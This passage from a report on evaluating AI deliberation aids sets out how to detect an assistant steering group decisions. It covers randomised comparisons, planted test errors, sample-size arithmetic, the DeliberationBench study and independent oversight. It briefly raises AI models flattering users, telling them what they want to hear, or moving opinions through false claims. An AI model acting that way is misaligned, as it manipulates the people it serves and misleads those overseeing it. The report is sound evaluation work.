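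The comparison with genuine arguments is essential. Non-vegans rated the vegans' imitations 4.46 out of 7 on average, and real non-vegans' arguments 4.49. The imitations were therefore almost as convincing as the genuine arguments. But non-vegans weren't very enthusiastic about either, so only 32 per cent of the imitations would have passed if the standard had been that raters "agree".

Brand and colleagues also found no sign that people who said they often discussed the topic with opponents did better on the test, so counting such conversations is a poor substitute for it. Because the researchers removed insults from the arguments before showing them to raters, the test measures whether people know the other side's reasons, but not whether they respect them.

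At the hospital, a manager who wants to hire staff would write the case for checking the referral records first. People who favour checking would rate it alongside genuine arguments for that view. These raters would come from other groups, because the manager's own colleagues might recognise the writing.

This test should come after the final vote because it can change people's minds. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 participants recruited through a university argued for their own side or the opposite one while peers tried to spot who was pretending. People who argued for the opposite side moved towards it. Those who did so in writing also felt warmer towards opponents immediately afterwards, but the researchers could no longer detect this two to six weeks later. Only 52 people were in the writing sessions,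 so a smaller effect may have lasted without being detected. Still, the health service should repeat its main questions after about a month.

The service has to define success for the decision before the test begins. The experiments on choosing a city and a job candidate showed that it matters a great deal whether success requires a majority or unanimity. It is best to report results under both definitions, along with how often unanimous groups were right.

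To measure participation, two people who don't know the purpose of the test can read each transcript and mark who first made each point and whether anyone else built on it, answered it or included it in the conclusion. Suppose a clerk makes four points and the others take up one, while a manager makes five and they take up four. The two made nearly the same number of points, but the group used 25 per cent of the clerk's and 80 per cent of the manager's. Some points deserve to be ignored, so the fairest comparison uses the hidden profile task, where the researchers know which facts matter and who held them.

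The service can test control of assumptions by planting an error, such as a false cancellation rate, that decides the ranking in each group's simulation. The group gets one point each for noticing the error, finding where it came from, changing it and seeing that the ranking reverses. The simulation should also contain a few true assumptions that look odd, so that a group can't score well by rejecting everything. If the tool only writes summaries, the service can plant a remark that nobody made. The service should tell participants about the errors afterwards, and never plant any in a real decision.

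### Detecting steering when no answer is right

Nobody can mark a group's division of a budget as correct or incorrect. But if groups are randomly assigned to versions of the tool, the groups using each version should on average want the same things beforehand, so a consistent difference in what they decide must come from the version they used.

Suppose 200 groups choose what to do first about the waiting list.

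| First choice | Groups with version A | Groups with version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hire staff | 50 | 34 |
| Check referral records | 30 | 46 |
| Publish waiting times | 20 | 20 |

Both versions could have the same satisfaction scores and level of agreement, and neither might ever recommend anything. But if the version made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 100. An evaluator can check this by shuffling the labels "A" and "B" among the groups thousands of times and counting how often a gap at least this large appears.

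The evaluator needs to compare the whole spread of decisions, because two versions can produce the same average but very different decisions. If every group with version A gives equipment 30 per cent of the budget, while half the groups with version B give it 10 per cent and the other half 50 per cent, the average is 30 per cent for both. Measuring only how far people change their minds is also insufficient, since two versions could move people equally far in opposite directions.

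The unit of analysis has to be the group, because its members influence one another. The evaluator should also name the main comparisons in advance and choose a sample large enough to detect differences in them. Parisi and colleagues did not do this for the shifts between charities.

A difference in results between groups using the two versions shows that the aid influenced them, but not necessarily that it steered them. Version B might have drawn out the booking clerk's point about referrals more often. To check, the service could repeat the comparison with new groups and tell all of them about the referrals at the start. If the difference disappears, it probably arose because some groups hadn't heard about the referrals. Otherwise, the evaluator should look at how the versions order, word and repeat the options.

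Finding no difference between two versions doesn't prove neutrality, because both could push groups the same way. Models trained on similar text are likely enough to do this that the unaided and human-led groups are needed here too. Those groups aren't a neutral standard, but if the AI groups differ from both, the organisers have something specific to investigate.

### How many groups the test needs

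Parisi and colleagues calculated their sample size with a standard formula:

G = (z for significance + z for power)² ÷ d²

G is the number of groups, and d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. The usual target of 80 per cent gives a z of 0.842. The z for significance rises with the number of comparisons, because each comparison adds another chance of a false positive.

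Their experiment with three AI models involved three comparisons, so they divided the usual 5 per cent significance level by three, which gives a z of 2.394. They wanted to detect an effect of 0.35:

(2.394 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.35² = 10.47 ÷ 0.1225 = 85.5, or 86 groups

Their experiment with two kinds of facilitator involved two comparisons and aimed to detect an effect of 0.19:

(2.241 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.19² = 9.50 ÷ 0.0361 = 263.3, or 264 groups

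The smaller effect needs about three times as many groups, because halving d quadruples the number.

Parisi and colleagues recruited 258 people for the first experiment, exactly enough for 86 groups of three, and 796 for the second, enough for 265 groups. They excluded a whole group whenever one member left, so they finished with 68 and 225 groups. By the same power formula, their statistical power fell from 80 per cent to about 69 per cent in the first experiment and 73 per cent in the second.

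If individuals dropped out independently, a dropout rate of about 8 per cent would be enough to lose 18 of 86 groups of three. The same rate would eliminate more than a third of groups of six. To finish with 86 groups of three at that rate, an organiser would have to start with about 109.

These figures apply when every group tries every version, as Parisi and colleagues' groups did. This design needs fewer participants, but each round needs a different task, and the order of the versions has to vary because groups improve with practice. It also works badly for testing planted assumptions, since people who have found one will look for the next. If each group uses only one version, detecting an effect of 0.35 with three comparisons takes about 171 groups per version. The health service's four conditions would require 684 groups, or more than 2,000 people even in groups of three.

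Detecting steering can take even more groups. Even with a single comparison, the service would need about 390 groups per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share of groups that choose hiring. Private votes before the discussion can reduce this number, because they account for some of the differences between groups.

Few hospitals could manage that alone. A developer that sells the same tool to thousands of groups could, and buyers should ask for the results. A pilot of ten meetings can't show that a tool is free of steering, but it can still find common faults. If a tool attributes remarks to the wrong person in 30 per cent of meetings, the pilot has a 97 per cent chance of revealing the fault at least once.

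### Human deliberation as a standard

Another approach is to test whether an AI changes people's opinions the way a good discussion with other people would. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a representative sample of the public takes a survey, studies balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then takes the survey again.

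The researchers used four American polls from between 2019 and 2023, which covered 65 proposals on topics such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and gave each one a related set of proposals to rate from 0 to 10. Three quarters of the participants discussed their proposals with one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rest talked to the AI about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

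Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with an AI. This association was statistically significant for the political questions and the chatbot questions, but the researchers found no such association in the travel group. People rated some of the six models as much more accurate, compelling or enjoyable than others, but all six had similar effects on opinions, so a model's ratings did not indicate how much it influenced people.

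The AI conversations did not reproduce all the effects of the polls. People's opinions became more alike in the polls but slightly more varied after the AI conversations, though the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Only the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

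The main argument for this standard is that people who disagree about a carbon target can still agree on a fair way to discuss it. Participants in a deliberative poll hear from opponents and from experts on different sides, so they have a good chance of changing their minds for reasons they accept. The standard also gives evaluators something to compare an AI with when the question has no right answer.

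The comparison covers only results, so a chatbot could produce the same shift as a poll through flattery or false claims. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ, and warn developers not to train models to match the polls. Such training would reward a model for moving opinions to the expected place, whatever method it used.

A correlation can also miss a bias that affects every proposal equally. Suppose support for three proposals changes by +1, 0 and −1 points in a poll, but by +3, +2 and +1 points after people talk to an AI. The changes are perfectly correlated, although the AI has raised support for all three proposals, including the one that lost support in the poll. Evaluators should therefore also compare the size and direction of each change.

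The polls have weaknesses. Somebody chooses the experts and the briefing material, and opinions on a subject like AI can become outdated within a few years. All the data came from the United States, and Hewitt and colleagues note that the idea of deliberation behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. An AI might also improve on a poll by supplying a fact the briefing left out, but it would score lower on the benchmark for doing so.

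The benchmark is therefore more useful for spotting problems than for approving a model. If a model moves opinion in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll, somebody should find out why, especially if the change would benefit the company that made the model. The benchmark's results also come from private conversations, so they don't show how the same models would act as facilitators. Most local decisions, such as how to shorten one hospital's waiting list, have no deliberative poll to compare against, so the groups with human facilitators are the nearest substitute.

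### Evaluation during use

A tool that passes the test can still fail later. The developer may replace the model, staff may stop checking its summaries, or managers may start using it for decisions it wasn't meant for. The health service should record which model and instructions each meeting used, and treat a major change to either as a new tool. Within a day, it can run saved transcripts through the new version and compare the new summaries with the old ones. This will show missing or invented points, but not how people would respond to the new summaries, so a larger change needs testing with new groups.

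The service can also continue the experiment on a small scale by running a random one in ten suitable meetings without the AI. After a few hundred meetings, it could see whether groups with the tool still choose differently from groups without it. It should track how often people reject or change the AI's draft, in case groups have started letting the tool decide.

The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* offer a standard for citizens' assemblies that also suits AI tools. Members should be able to report bias and suggest changes while the process is running. They should have the final say over the wording of recommendations and get support to write a minority report. The OECD also wants outsiders to be able to audit any results that online tools calculate, and suggests using transcripts to check how long different kinds of people speak.

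The evaluator should start before the first meeting and schedule a follow-up to ask people what happened to their recommendations. It also helps to ask designers and participants matching questions, as in the Protocol of Canberra, and look for differences between their answers.

For processes that last several days or more, the OECD recommends an independent evaluator, who has no stake in the policy, took no part in designing or running the process, and doesn't answer to anyone who did. Of the deliberative processes in its 2020 review, only 7 per cent had an independent evaluation, while 67 per cent relied on members' own reports.

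By that standard, neither the tool's developer nor the managers who bought it should be in charge. A company can decide which studies to release, and a buyer can't count on its researchers to be candid, although Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind did publish unflattering results about Google's own model. The developer should supply logs and technical help, and someone else should choose the measures, analyse the data and publish the results.

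It also helps if the body that pays for an evaluation doesn't choose the evaluator. The OECD gives the example of Ireland, where the prime minister's department paid for research evaluating the Citizens' Assembly, but the Irish Research Council ran the award process. A health service could ask a university or research council to run the award process for its own evaluation.

Participants should help design the evaluation too. Healthy Democracy, an organisation that runs citizens' panels, has let small committees of panel members design their own evaluations, and they chose daily feedback forms and a detailed survey of their fellow members. On Tarawa, by contrast, the project team helped decide which steps the evaluator would ask about. A staff committee could add questions that the managers and the developer wouldn't think to ask, and could help decide which results would lead the service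 to suspend the tool. The service should agree on these limits before it starts to depend on the tool, because afterwards it will be easy to find reasons to wait for more data.
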